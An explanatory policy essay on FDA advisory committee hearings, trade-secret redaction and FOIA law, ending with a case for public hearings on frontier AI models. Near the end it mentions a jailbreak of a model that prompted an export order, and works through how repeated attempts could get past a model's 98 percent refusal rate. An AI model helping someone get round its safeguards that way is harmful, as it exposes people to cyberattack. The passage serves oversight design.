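# FDA advisory committee hearings, trade secrets and the public review of frontier AI

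## How an FDA advisory committee meets in public

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines and medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Its own physicians, statisticians and other scientists review each application, mostly out of public view. For some products, usually those whose evidence is open to dispute, the agency also consults an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts who discuss the evidence at a public meeting and often vote on a question about it. The company whose product is under review, known as the sponsor, and FDA's reviewers both present their cases at the meeting. FDA then makes the decision itself.

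The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), a 1972 law, requires outside committees that advise federal agencies to hold open meetings and make their papers public, with some exceptions. GAO describes the aims of these rules as public access, public input and accountability.

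FDA can get some outside advice without going through any of the steps below, because FACA doesn't cover all of it. Under *Scope*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations (the compiled rules of US agencies), FDA may hire a consulting firm for advice, or bring a few experts together once to discuss a current problem, without creating an advisory committee. A group made up only of full-time government employees doesn't count as an advisory committee either. FDA also convenes what it calls expert panels, and its officials told GAO that FACA does not cover them.

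### Calling the meeting

Whether a product goes to a committee is mostly FDA's choice. The Commissioner, who heads the agency, may send any matter before FDA to a committee after concluding that a hearing would serve the public interest. The Code of Federal Regulations also lists subjects for which other provisions involve a committee, such as color additives and the classification of medical devices. Prescription drugs are on that list too, but not every new drug gets a hearing. Although companies apply for approval of cancer drugs year-round, the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee, which advises on those drugs, went more than nine months without meeting before the spring of 2026, according to BioSpace's *Two AstraZeneca drugs to be scrutinized in first FDA cancer advisory panel*.

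The meeting that ended the gap took place on April 30, 2026, and is a convenient example because FDA has published much of its record. The committee discussed two AstraZeneca drugs, the breast cancer tablet camizestrant in the morning and a prostate cancer drug in the afternoon.

FDA must publish a notice of each meeting in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least 15 days ahead, unless an emergency or another reason requires an immediate meeting. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *21 C.F.R. Subpart B—Meeting Procedures*, the notice must give the time and place, every item on the agenda, and the time set aside for the public. It must also identify which items the committee will discuss in closed session, and why.

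FDA announced the camizestrant meeting much earlier than required. It published *Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2026) on March 9, 52 days before the meeting. Anyone who wanted to speak had until April 8 to ask, and FDA said it would answer by April 9. Written comments received by April 16 would go to the committee members, while those received later, up to April 29, would go only to FDA.

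Before the meeting, FDA and the sponsor each prepare briefing documents for the members, which FDA posts publicly with trade secrets removed. In the camizestrant notice, FDA promised to post them at least two business days ahead, which meant by April 28. This timing was a little awkward for outsiders because, unless FDA posted early, they had to sign up to speak, and write any comment they wanted the committee to read, before they could see the evidence as FDA and AstraZeneca would present it. Speakers could still revise their talks in the last two days, and at least one had plainly read the briefing document.

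Committee members get much more information than the audience. The Commissioner gives them everything he or she considers relevant. Unlike someone in the audience, a member may also ask for anything else in FDA's hands that would help in reaching an independent judgment. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the raw data behind a summary as an example, so a member who distrusts a graph can ask for the numbers behind it.

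### Who sits at the table

Nine people could vote on camizestrant. Only three were standing members of the committee, and a fourth standing member was absent. FDA had brought in the other six as temporary members for that morning: three cancer physicians, two biostatisticians and a patient representative.

Standing members usually serve for up to four years. FDA generally finds them by asking for nominations in the Federal Register, and most become "special government employees", a part-time status that puts them under federal conflict-of-interest law. A committee's charter sets its size and makeup. GAO found, for instance, that the two committees that deal with opioid painkillers each have places for 11 core voting members, one of whom represents consumers.

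Industry has a nonvoting seat on the committee. Tara Frenkl of Bayer held it on April 30, representing drug companies in general rather than any one firm. In April 2025 the Commissioner announced that FDA would remove industry representatives wherever the law allowed, but the law did not allow that for this committee. Six FDA officials and reviewers also sat at the table without votes.

Neil Vasan, a breast oncologist at NYU Langone Health, chaired the meeting. The chair keeps order, recognizes speakers, can end a discussion or adjourn the meeting, and votes like any other member. Joyce Frimpong of FDA, the designated federal officer, sat next to him. *Meetings of an advisory committee*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires this officer to call the meeting or approve it in advance, approve the agenda, and be present throughout. She may also adjourn the meeting. If members became worried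 about a drug that FDA had not put before them, they could not meet as a committee to discuss it without her approval.

### The four portions of a meeting

*Portions of advisory committee meetings*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, divides a meeting into four parts. Two of them are open.

Every meeting must include an open public hearing, when outsiders may speak. During the open committee discussion, the members discuss the matter before them while the public watches. Audience members may join in only with the chair's consent.

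The other two portions are closed. In a closed presentation of data, the committee hears information that FDA may not lawfully disclose, such as a trade secret. If a summary can convey the point without the secret, the presenter must give the summary in the open part of the meeting. Closed committee deliberations require a specific decision by the Commissioner. No meeting may be entirely closed, and many have no closed part. FDA announced the April 30 meeting as open to the public.

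In practice the open discussion takes up most of the day. FDA's *Agenda* (2026) for the camizestrant session ran as follows:

| Time | Item |
|---|---|
| 8:00 | Call to order and conflict-of-interest statement |
| 8:10 | FDA's opening remarks |
| 8:25 | Open public hearing |
| 8:55 | AstraZeneca's presentations |
| 9:40 | FDA's presentation |
| 10:35 | Clarifying questions |
| 11:00 | Committee discussion and vote |

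About 1,850 people attended over the day, according to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026). They could attend at FDA's campus in Maryland or online. At the start, Vasan asked the members not to discuss the drug during breaks, so that their discussion would take place in public. He said this was in the spirit of FACA.

### The open public hearing

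The public hearing must last at least an hour, unless the speakers finish sooner. It normally comes first in the meeting. When a meeting has more than one topic, FDA can split the time. On April 30, it set aside half an hour in the morning and half an hour in the afternoon.

People who want to be sure of a slot write to FDA beforehand, outlining what they plan to say and how much time they would like. FDA staff then set the length of each slot before the meeting. In its guidance on these hearings, FDA (2013) described five to ten minutes as usual. The agency can ask people with similar views to combine their talks, and it can hold a lottery if too many sign up. Patients, doctors, advocacy groups and rival companies may speak, but the sponsor may not, since it has its own place on the agenda. FDA encourages speakers to disclose financial ties to the companies involved but does not require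 it.

The Code of Federal Regulations sets the rest of the procedure, which is deliberately loose. The chair may give a speaker extra time but may not shorten a slot without the speaker's consent. Only the chair and the other committee members may question a speaker. A speaker may question a member if that member agrees. Courtroom rules of evidence do not apply, so nobody can object that a statement is hearsay or move to strike it. Participants may comment on and rebut others' presentations, as long as they do not interrupt.

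FDA's transcript, *Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee (ODAC) Meeting* (2026), records seven presentations of up to four minutes each on the morning of April 30. Two opposed approval and five supported it.

Ming-Hei Tai, a hospital pharmacist from Michigan, spoke first. He argued that the trial had never established that a positive blood test was a good enough reason to change a patient's treatment, and that approval would encourage other companies to run trials with the same flaw. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the National Center for Health Research and has had breast cancer herself, wanted proof that patients would live longer. On the other side, the oncologist Joyce O'Shaughnessy, who disclosed that AstraZeneca had paid her as a consultant, argued that patients value extra time on a treatment that leaves them feeling well. Kacie Flaherty, a patient diagnosed with stage 4 breast cancer at 35,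 wanted as much warning as possible of when her current drugs would stop working. A nurse from a patient charity read a statement from another patient, Deanna Hirsch, who could not come because she had treatment that morning.

Outsiders can put an argument on the record at these meetings, but they have no way to press anyone for an answer. One of Tai's criticisms of the trial was that patients in the comparison group never got a chance to take camizestrant later. Sarah Sammons, an oncologist who spoke fourth, gave three reasons why offering the drug later had not been practical. Tai had used his four minutes and could not reply, and no committee member asked either of them a question, although FDA's guidance encourages members to do so. After the last statement, Vasan announced that the committee would take no more comments from the audience.

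### Two readings of the same trial

The main debate at a meeting on a new drug is between the sponsor and FDA's reviewers. A rough understanding of the SERENA-6 trial helps in following their debate over camizestrant.

Patients with this type of metastatic breast cancer usually start on two drugs, an aromatase inhibitor, which lowers the body's estrogen, and a CDK4/6 inhibitor, which slows cell division. Doctors normally change the treatment when scans show that the cancer is growing. In many patients the tumor first acquires a mutation in a gene called ESR1, which lets it grow without estrogen, and a blood test can find the mutation before anything shows on a scan. AstraZeneca wanted to know whether doctors should switch drugs when the blood test finds the mutation. It screened about 3,300 patients, found the mutation in 548, and randomly assigned 315 whose scans still looked stable. Half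 replaced the aromatase inhibitor with camizestrant straight away, while the other half stayed on their original drugs.

The median time before the cancer progressed was 16 months for patients who switched and 9 months for those who did not. The hazard ratio was 0.44, meaning that switching cut the risk of progression or death at any given time by 56 percent.

FDA's reviewers accepted that the trial had met its main goal but objected that it had compared the wrong things. Mirat Shah, who led the clinical review team, told the committee that SERENA-6 tested switching early against not switching, while the open question in the clinic is whether to switch early or at the usual time, when scans show the cancer growing. Nobody in the comparison group received camizestrant at that later point, so the new drug might look good simply because patients started it sooner. They might live no longer,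 and might even lose time by giving up a treatment that was still working. Data on overall survival could settle this, but the final results were not due until 2028, and even then the trial was probably too small to give a clear answer. Shah also raised a safety problem. One patient in an earlier study had needed defibrillation while taking camizestrant with a drug that can disturb the heart's rhythm.

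Cynthia Huang-Bartlett, who heads the drug's clinical program at AstraZeneca, conceded to the committee that the company had not designed the trial to show that switching early beats switching later. The company argued that the delay was worth having for its own sake, and that the drug's benefit is wasted if patients wait. Massimo Cristofanilli, an oncologist whom AstraZeneca pays as a consultant, cited an earlier trial of the same strategy with a different drug, in which 68 percent of the comparison group switched after their cancer had progressed and got a median of only 3.5 months from switching. AstraZeneca's Ingrid Mayer added that FDA had agreed to the design and the main measure of success in 2021.

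AstraZeneca had also measured the time until the cancer progressed a second time, and the risk was 37 percent lower among patients who had switched early. Shah called this figure unreliable because doctors had been free to judge the second progression in different ways, and because patients had gone on to a wide mix of treatments after the first. The company responded with a reanalysis that used a single standard for reading scans, and found a 36 percent reduction. The reanalysis did not address the mix of treatments.

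An FDA advisory committee meeting is adversarial in the sense that parties with opposing interests argue in public from the same evidence before a panel independent of both, though it is not a trial. People in the room know enough to notice when an answer misses the question.

The committee asks the questions, and neither side may cross-examine the other. On April 30, the committee had 25 minutes set aside for questions. FDA also has a more courtlike procedure, the formal evidentiary hearing. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a person with a right to one may give up that right and ask for an advisory committee instead.

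FDA also has more control over the meeting than the company does. It calls the meeting, appoints the temporary members, approves the agenda and writes the question for the vote. On April 30, FDA and AstraZeneca each had 45 minutes to present, but FDA also gave 15 minutes of opening remarks, so it spoke both before and after the company. AstraZeneca's advantage was that it had run the trial and knew the data firsthand.

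### The vote

The committee voted on whether SERENA-6 had demonstrated a "clinically meaningful benefit" for patients who switch based on the blood test. Three members voted yes and six voted no. According to FDA's minutes, those in favor thought that holding back the disease, and perhaps delaying chemotherapy, was a real gain for patients. Those against wanted evidence on survival before changing how doctors treat this cancer, and several agreed with FDA that the trial had not answered the central question. In the afternoon, the committee backed AstraZeneca's prostate cancer drug by seven votes to one, with one abstention.

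Vasan was among the three who voted yes, according to BioSpace's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*. An observer quoted in the article complained that the panel had fixated on survival, even though FDA and AstraZeneca had both explained at the outset that the trial could not be expected to settle that question. The complaint has some merit, but a member could also reasonably conclude that a trial unable to settle the main question did not justify a yes vote.

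A simple majority of the voting members present decides a matter, and under the Code of Federal Regulations any voting member may file a separate report with a minority view. Committees do not always side with FDA's staff. On July 29, 2026, a panel voted 9 to 3 that Capricor had not shown its cell therapy for a muscle-wasting disease to be effective, and FDA's scientists leaned the same way (Fidler 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). A day later, a panel voted 10 to 3 in favor of Replimune's melanoma treatment, although FDA's scientists had argued that the company's survival analysis could not be interpreted (Gardner 2026, *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*).

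The committee's vote is advice, and nothing in the procedure stops FDA from going against it. After the camizestrant meeting, Fierce Biotech wrote in *AstraZeneca's camizestrant ambitions stumble as FDA panel rejects novel oral SERD proposal* that approval looked unlikely because FDA's own review was negative too. On September 4, 2026, FDA (2026) announced that it had approved the drug anyway, through accelerated approval, a route that lets a company start selling a drug on early evidence of benefit while it gathers more. AstraZeneca's tablet, now branded Etcamah, was approved for a use close to the one the committee had voted down, as The Cancer Letter's *FDA grants accelerated approval to camizestrant combination for HR+ metastatic breast cancer* (2026) reported.

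### Terms for the review of AI

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers and outside testers run dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether such a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The records of these tests can contain hazardous details, meaning parts that would help someone cause harm if they became public, such as a working method of attack that the model produced.

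## How trade secrets are kept out of the public record

Before an advisory committee meeting, FDA gives members the full briefing documents and posts a public version with the protected passages removed.

FACA requires FDA to publish a committee's papers, except for material exempt under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law under which anyone may request federal records. FDA interpreted the two laws in *Disclosure of Materials Provided to Advisory Committees* (1999) to mean that the remaining material must be public before or at the meeting whenever practicable. The exemption that matters most to drug companies is Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and other commercial or financial information that is "privileged or confidential".

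### What the law protects

FDA's regulations define both kinds of protected information, trade secrets and confidential commercial information. *Part 20—Public Information*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), defines a trade secret as a "commercially valuable plan, formula, process, or device" that a company uses to make or process goods and that results from innovation or substantial effort. It must relate directly to production, so the recipe for a tablet's coating could qualify. Confidential commercial information is broader and covers valuable information that a company uses in its business, such as a list of suppliers, if it is of a type that companies customarily hold in strict confidence and don't disclose to the public.

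FDA may not release trade secrets or confidential commercial information to the public. The Commissioner may choose to release many other exempt records, but not these. A company can't gain this protection just by stamping a page "confidential", because FDA has no obligation to honor the stamp. It also can't reclaim information that it has already lawfully given to a member of the public.

The distinction between the two kinds matters for safety data, and FDA used to blur it. The agency once used a definition of a trade secret from a 1939 summary of the common law, which covered almost any information that gave a business an advantage over competitors who lacked it. In 1979 the Public Citizen Health Research Group, a consumer advocacy organization, asked FDA for records of complications from the artificial lenses that surgeons implant after removing cataracts. Manufacturers were selling the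 lenses while FDA required more study of their safety. FDA withheld many of the records, calling them trade secrets.

A federal appeals court in Washington rejected that reasoning. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Food and Drug Administration*, Judge Edwards (1983) wrote that FDA's definition left nothing for the "commercial or financial information" part of the exemption to cover, and the government's lawyer could not give the judges a single example of something it would still cover. The court adopted the narrow definition tied to production, which FDA's regulation now repeats almost word for word. The Department of Justice called the ruling a "sharp departure" from what nearly all courts had accepted.

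Public Citizen still lost most of the case. The court found that the complication reports were commercial because manufacturers needed a safety record to win approval, and it accepted that competitors could use most of the documents to do real damage to the manufacturers. It sent seven documents back to the trial court to reconsider. Under FOIA, then, reports of a product's harms are not trade secrets, but a company may be able to keep them from the public as confidential commercial information.

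### How much harm a company must show

Edwards's court used a 1974 test. Commercial information was confidential if releasing it would make such information harder for the government to obtain in future, or would cause "substantial harm" to the company's competitive position. The harm had to come from competitors using the information, not from embarrassment or bad publicity. This limit is useful when the information concerns a drug's side effects.

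The Supreme Court rejected this test in 2019, in a case involving Argus Leader Media, a South Dakota newspaper publisher. The publisher had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the food stamp program received in benefits. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 stores but withheld the amounts. After two days of testimony, a trial court found the predicted competitive harm speculative and ordered the department to release the amounts.

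Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for six justices, reversed that outcome. He held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy, according to the Department of Justice's summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). He found no basis in the statute for also requiring substantial competitive harm. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, agreed that the old test was too strict, but he would still have required "genuine harm" to the owner's business. He worried that FOIA, which exists partly to let the public examine dealings between government and business, would fail at this if the two could keep a record secret simply because both wanted to. The legal scholar Varadarajan (2021) predicted that the ruling would "dramatically expand" what companies can shield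 from public view.

In *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, the Department of Justice told agencies to stop applying the substantial-harm test and to ask instead whether the company customarily keeps the information private and whether the government gave some assurance, express or implied, that it would also keep it private. The Court did not decide whether that assurance is necessary.

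A weaker harm requirement still applies, though, because Congress amended FOIA in 2016. For requests made after June 30 of that year, an agency may withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if the law prohibits disclosure. Argus Leader's request was too old for the amendment to apply.

One dispute over FDA records involved Exondys 51, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. FDA's reviewers unanimously recommended against approving it because of weaknesses in the manufacturer's two studies, which involved the same 12 patients, but Janet Woodcock, who headed FDA's drug center, overruled them in 2016. Charles Seife, a journalism professor, then asked FDA for the manufacturer's records. FDA gave him about 45,000 pages but blacked out some passages, including parts of the reports on those two studies.

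In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), FDA and the company Sarepta argued that FOIA Exemption 4 protects confidentiality itself, so that releasing a secret would always count as harm. Seife argued that they had to show a loss of economic value, calculated the way a court calculates damages. Judge Chin instead held that the exemption protects a company's commercial or financial interests, and that an agency must foresee harm to those interests to withhold information. He found that FDA and Sarepta had met this standard, so the passages stayed secret. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of Competitive Harm* adds that the harm need not be substantial.

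That is probably the best short answer to what replaced the old test, but it is not fully settled. Chin's court covers only New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and a trial court in California had earlier taken the view that FDA and Sarepta favored. The 2016 amendment also lets agencies withhold information when the law prohibits disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act bars federal employees from releasing certain business information, and Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues New Guidance on Exemption 4* cites a ruling that the act covers the same information as Exemption 4. If so, an agency might be able to withhold that information without showing harm. Chin upheld the redactions because of the harm to Sarepta, so his ruling did not depend on this argument.

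FDA wrote the 2016 requirement into its regulations in 2022. Its earlier guidance on briefing documents, *Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), uses the language of the 1974 test. FDA says there that it will generally publish certain kinds of information unless the sponsor shows that disclosure is likely to cause "substantial competitive harm". FDA still listed the guidance as final in September 2024, five years after the Supreme Court rejected that test.

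The outdated wording may matter less than it seems. The Department of Justice reads the 2019 decision to mean that information is no longer confidential if an agency warns companies in advance that it will publish it, and FDA's guidance gives sponsors roughly that warning. FDA also relies on separate regulations, which it reads as allowing it to release summaries of the evidence on a pending product when a committee is about to discuss them. But the guidance is not binding, and a sponsor could now argue that FDA is asking it to prove more harm than the law requires.

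### Redacting a briefing document

The guidance lists what FDA normally publishes and what it normally withholds. FDA describes neither list as complete or absolute.

| Normally public | Normally withheld |
|---|---|
| Summaries of safety and effectiveness data | Raw data, such as complete listings of individual patients' results |
| Summaries of adverse reactions | Manufacturing processes and quality control |
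| Study protocols and statistical analyses | Ingredients and formulation details not on the label |
| Proposed labeling, including doses and warnings | Suppliers, customers, production costs and product failure rates |
| General descriptions of how the product works | Engineering details outside both the label and the meeting's agenda |
| Anything the sponsor has already made public | Information that would invade someone's privacy |

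These lists let a committee argue in public about whether a product is safe and works, while how it is made stays private. Withholding the raw data limits outsiders, who can compare FDA's summary of a trial with the sponsor's but can't rerun either analysis.

Suppose a company called Alder has applied to sell a heart drug, and FDA decides to consult a committee. Under the guidance, FDA aims to tell Alder about the meeting 55 business days (about 11 weeks) beforehand. It explains what the meeting will focus on and may suggest what Alder should cover in its briefing document.

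Alder must first decide whether to include any trade secrets in its document. If FDA can publish the whole document, Alder has until 22 business days before the meeting to submit it. If Alder wants to redact anything, it must submit a full version and a redacted version by 42 business days before the meeting, four weeks earlier. FDA strongly encourages sponsors to leave secrets out, and the later deadline gives them a practical reason to do so. But FDA checks a document marked for public release only for private details about people, not for trade secrets, so a company that includes a secret by mistake should not expect FDA to catch it.

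Alder redacts three things: a description of the coating that makes its tablet dissolve slowly, the laboratory results of every patient in its trial, and an analysis of several cases of liver injury. The redacted copy should show how much is missing, for instance with a note that two paragraphs have been deleted. Alder should also explain in detail why each passage is exempt.

FDA answers on day 34. It accepts the first two redactions, since the coating is a manufacturing matter and the laboratory results are raw data. It objects to the third because the liver analysis summarizes safety data. Alder replies that a rival with a similar drug could use the analysis to choose safer patients for its own trial. The two sides have from day 33 to day 29 to discuss the matter, and on day 28 FDA makes a final decision that the analysis should be public.

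The guidance gives sponsors four options at this point. Alder can remove the liver analysis from its document, although the injuries might still come up at the meeting because FDA's reviewers write their own briefing document. It can accept FDA's decision and submit final versions with only the coating and the laboratory results redacted. It can also go to federal court to stop the release. FDA would then withhold the disputed passage and might postpone the meeting until the dispute was over, which a company that wants to start selling its drug has reason to avoid. The fourth option, submitting a single public version, is for sponsors that agree with FDA that nothing in their document is exempt, so it doesn't fit Alder's case.

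Alder can't add new material after day 28, and its final versions are due on day 22. Between days 21 and 14, FDA sends the complete documents to the committee members. It also sends Alder the public version of FDA's own briefing document. From day 13 to day 9, Alder can object if it thinks this version would reveal one of its trade secrets, and FDA settles any objections by day 7. Alder can go to court over FDA's document too.

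FDA then posts both documents. Committee members have nearly three weeks or more with the evidence, while the public may have only two full business days. Much of the difference comes from the time FDA and the sponsor spend settling what to remove. The whole process takes 11 weeks, and whether an AI developer could wait that long before releasing a model is a separate question.

FDA also tells the members in writing which passages they may not discuss in open session. Its regulations require members to keep the secrets they see, just as FDA's employees must. To be consistent, Alder should not praise the coating in its public presentation once FDA has agreed that the coating is secret.

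These rules all protect commercial value and personal privacy, and it is not at all clear that they would cover a passage whose only problem was that it could help someone build a weapon.

### Closing part of a meeting

If members need to discuss the coating itself, FDA can close part of the meeting under 21 C.F.R. 14.27, reproduced on the legal reference site FindLaw. The designated federal officer or another FDA employee explains in a written request what the committee will discuss and why the public should not hear it. The Commissioner decides, with the agreement of FDA's chief counsel.

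To close part of a hearing, the Commissioner must find that federal law permits the closing and that closing is necessary. The closed part must be as short as possible.

FDA may ordinarily close a session to review trade secrets or confidential commercial information. It may also close one to review law enforcement files, matters whose discussion would clearly invade someone's privacy, or draft regulations and other internal documents whose early release would significantly impede the agency's work. It ordinarily may not close a discussion of general test methods for a class of drugs, information that is already public, or the committee's advice on a matter that would not itself justify closing the session. In Alder's case, the members could hear about the coating in private but would normally have to discuss and vote on the drug in public.

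The regulation allows FDA to close discussion of an otherwise public matter only if the matter can't feasibly be separated from a trade secret, or if discussing it openly would compromise the closed discussion. A sponsor's objection that its secrets come up in every part of the discussion would have to meet this fairly demanding standard. Under the same standard, FDA must remove the protected words from a document and release the rest of the page unless the two are "inextricably intertwined".

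When the subject is a trade secret or confidential commercial information, the regulation lists who may stay:

- the voting members of the committee
- nonvoting consumer representatives who are also special government employees
- the designated federal officer and a transcriber
- consultants, and FDA employees whom the chair invites
- the people presenting the secret, with a reasonable number of colleagues or advisers

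The industry representative is missing from this list. Had AstraZeneca needed to present a trade secret at the camizestrant meeting, Tara Frenkl of Bayer would have had to leave the room, which makes sense because Bayer is another drug company. If FDA instead closes a session to discuss its own internal documents, all committee members may attend, including nonvoting ones, but consultants and employees of other federal agencies may not.

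FDA can't admit a friendly analyst or reporter to a closed session while keeping critics out. If the chair and the designated federal officer allow even one person who is not on the list to attend, the session becomes open to anyone who is interested. If a journalist slips in unnoticed, the officials must make the journalist leave at once, and the session stays closed. FDA's regulations treat documents in a similar way, so a record properly released to one member of the public is generally available to all.

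### Records of a closed session

FDA must have every part of a meeting transcribed or recorded, including the closed parts. Nobody else may record a closed session. According to CustomsMobile's *Minutes and reports of advisory committee meetings*, which reproduces the regulations, FDA keeps the closed transcript confidential and may not discard or erase it. The transcript also stays out of the administrative record, the official file on which the committee bases its advice.

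The public learns more from the minutes, which must describe the matters discussed and the conclusions reached in every part of a meeting. Minutes of closed deliberations may not include protected data, and may not name individual members unless those members ask to be named. If a secret gets into the minutes by accident, FDA deletes it before release.

Some of these minutes become public once the committee approves them and the chair certifies them. If FDA has ordered a matter kept confidential, the public usually has to wait until the Commissioner acts on the committee's advice, but the Commissioner may release the minutes sooner if that would not interfere with the agency's or the committee's work. In the meantime, FDA must publish a brief summary of what the committee considered. A committee that holds a significant part of a meeting in private must also report on its activities at least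 once a year.

Outsiders can eventually learn what a closed session was about and what the committee concluded, but usually not which member argued for what. They also have to trust the officials who write the minutes, because there is no public transcript to check the minutes against.

### Publishing FDA's refusals

For a long time, companies controlled most of what the public learned when FDA turned down a drug. FDA sends the company a complete response letter explaining why it can't approve the drug in its current form and often what would improve the drug's chances. FDA traditionally treated these letters as confidential commercial information, so a company could argue for its drug at a public committee meeting, receive a refusal, and then describe the reasons in its own words.

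In Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, Josh Morrison, who heads the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, describes a 2015 study in which FDA researchers compared 61 of the agency's letters refusing approval with the companies' press releases. The press releases reflected only 93 of the 687 reasons FDA had given, about 14 percent. FDA returned to this finding in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), where, Morrison notes, it warned that selective disclosure can mislead patients and investors.

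In 2010, an FDA task force proposed publishing the letters. Companies objected that the letters contained confidential business information, and FDA did not act. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, favored publication at his confirmation hearing but decided against it in office. He said afterward that the obstacle was "never industry objections" but the number of staff needed to redact them. This is plausible given how much work a single briefing document takes.

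FDA began publishing letters in 2025 and later began releasing new ones soon after sending them to companies. It paused this practice in April 2026, after the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned it on behalf of an unnamed drug manufacturer. The petition's main procedural request was that FDA notify a company before publishing its letter, so that the company could contest the redactions. Sponsors already get this chance with briefing documents, and Morrison points out that FDA could grant the request and still release letters promptly.

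Some lawyers object to the publication itself, as well as the lack of notice. According to RAPS's *Expert*, Eva Temkin of the law firm Arnold & Porter argued at an industry conference that publishing letters about unapproved drugs violates FDA's own regulations and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Her objection has some force, because FDA's justification for much of what it releases about an unapproved drug before a committee meeting depends on the upcoming meeting. FDA might need a different justification for publishing a letter about a drug that no committee has discussed.

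FDA formally confirmed in July 2026 that it had paused the release of complete response letters, then started posting them again within days. By then Marty Makary, the commissioner who had championed the releases, had resigned. On November 12, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the releases seemed to have stopped again. If they don't resume, the public will go back to depending largely on companies' accounts of why FDA turned down their drugs.

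## The case for open hearings on frontier AI models

Developers of frontier AI models also control much of what the public hears about their products, because they usually run the tests themselves. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, complained that safety claims about AI "rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". This exaggerates a little, since developers can volunteer their models for testing by a small government center.

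Two organizations have drawn on the FDA's example to argue for better oversight of AI. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published lessons from the agency in 2024, and Third Way, a center-left think tank, called for mandatory vetting of frontier models in 2026. Third Way does not propose hearings, and the advisory committees that AI Now suggests would do other work. The proposal for FDA-style hearings, in which a panel questions a developer in public before its model is released, is therefore inferred from their arguments.

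### What AI Now took from FDA

For *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists to discuss whether the United States needs an "FDA for AI". The institute called the phrase a "blunt metaphor" and took no position on creating a new agency. It was more interested in how much the FDA has made drug companies learn and document.

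AI Now, citing the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to study them. To sell a drug, a company has to run trials, document them and give FDA the results. FDA then analyzes the data itself and sometimes reaches a different conclusion. A 2007 law also requires FDA to share the analysis behind its approvals of new drugs.

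AI companies have tended to prefer red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. AI Now objects that the company chooses the measures and keeps the process private. Red-teaming also doesn't show whether the system does its job, and AI Now wants regulators to weigh benefits against risks, as the FDA does.

The institute also distinguishes the users of an AI system from its "subjects", the people on whom someone else uses it. An employer that screens job applicants with AI is a user, while the applicants are subjects and rarely have any say. AI Now lists advisory committees under FACA among the powers that an AI regulator could borrow from existing agencies. These committees could help with standards, make recommendations on rules and guidance, or bring in the communities most at risk. Those tasks are general, whereas the panel on camizestrant had to judge whether one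 company's trial was good enough.

AI Now doubts that FDA's approach suits frontier models. It thinks the approach suits finished applications, such as a hiring tool, because a regulator can check whether the tool works for its stated purpose. Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model in advance, so it may be impossible to show that the model is safe and effective. AI Now suggests that financial regulation, which addresses risks that spread through a whole system, might be a better guide.

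That makes it awkward to cite AI Now in favor of hearings on frontier models. Asking the panel a narrower question would partly address the problem. A dangerous-capability evaluation might test whether a model lets someone without training carry out a cyberattack they otherwise couldn't. That question is about as specific as the one FDA put to its committee in April. But a hearing limited to such questions would miss most of the harms to subjects that AI Now has in mind.

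### Third Way and the Fable 5 order

Third Way's argument, in Mike Sexton's *Check Before Launch* (2026), starts from an export control directive that the US government issued on June 12, 2026. The directive effectively suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide. According to Sexton, the government did not base the order on a systematic evaluation. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and had alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government eventually lifted the restrictions without explaining why or saying what had changed to make the model safe.

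Sexton considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable as Fable 5, and he asks whether a similar call about GPT-5.5 would have produced a similar order. He also suggests the administration may have been punishing Anthropic after falling out with it over its dealings with the Department of War. He doesn't show that it was, but his complaint is only that decisions made this way look political, whether or not they are.

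Sexton wants to require every company to submit its frontier models for review before releasing them in the United States. A model that failed could not go on sale. The reviewer could be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that now tests models that developers volunteer, or a private auditor licensed by the government. Sexton says the evaluations should be "as transparent as practicable" so that the public can understand the decisions. He also wants reviewers to consult the intelligence agencies, which implies that some of the evidence would stay secret.

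Publishing a clear evaluation with reasons would address much of Sexton's complaint without a hearing. So the case for hearings depends on what live argument adds to a published document.

### What a hearing would add

Two parties who have studied the same data can expose problems that neither would bring up alone. AstraZeneca had little reason to mention the gap in its camizestrant trial in a press release, but FDA's reviewers had centered their case on it, and the company conceded it in public.

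Suppose an AI developer reports that its model refused 98 percent of requests for help with cyberattacks. Agency reviewers with the same test logs might point out that the developer tried each request only once. If every attempt has an independent 2 percent chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times would have about an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The developer might reply that its monitoring system would ban the attacker's account long before the hundredth attempt, and a panel member could then ask whether anyone had tested that. An audience could follow this argument even if the requests and the model's answers were never published.

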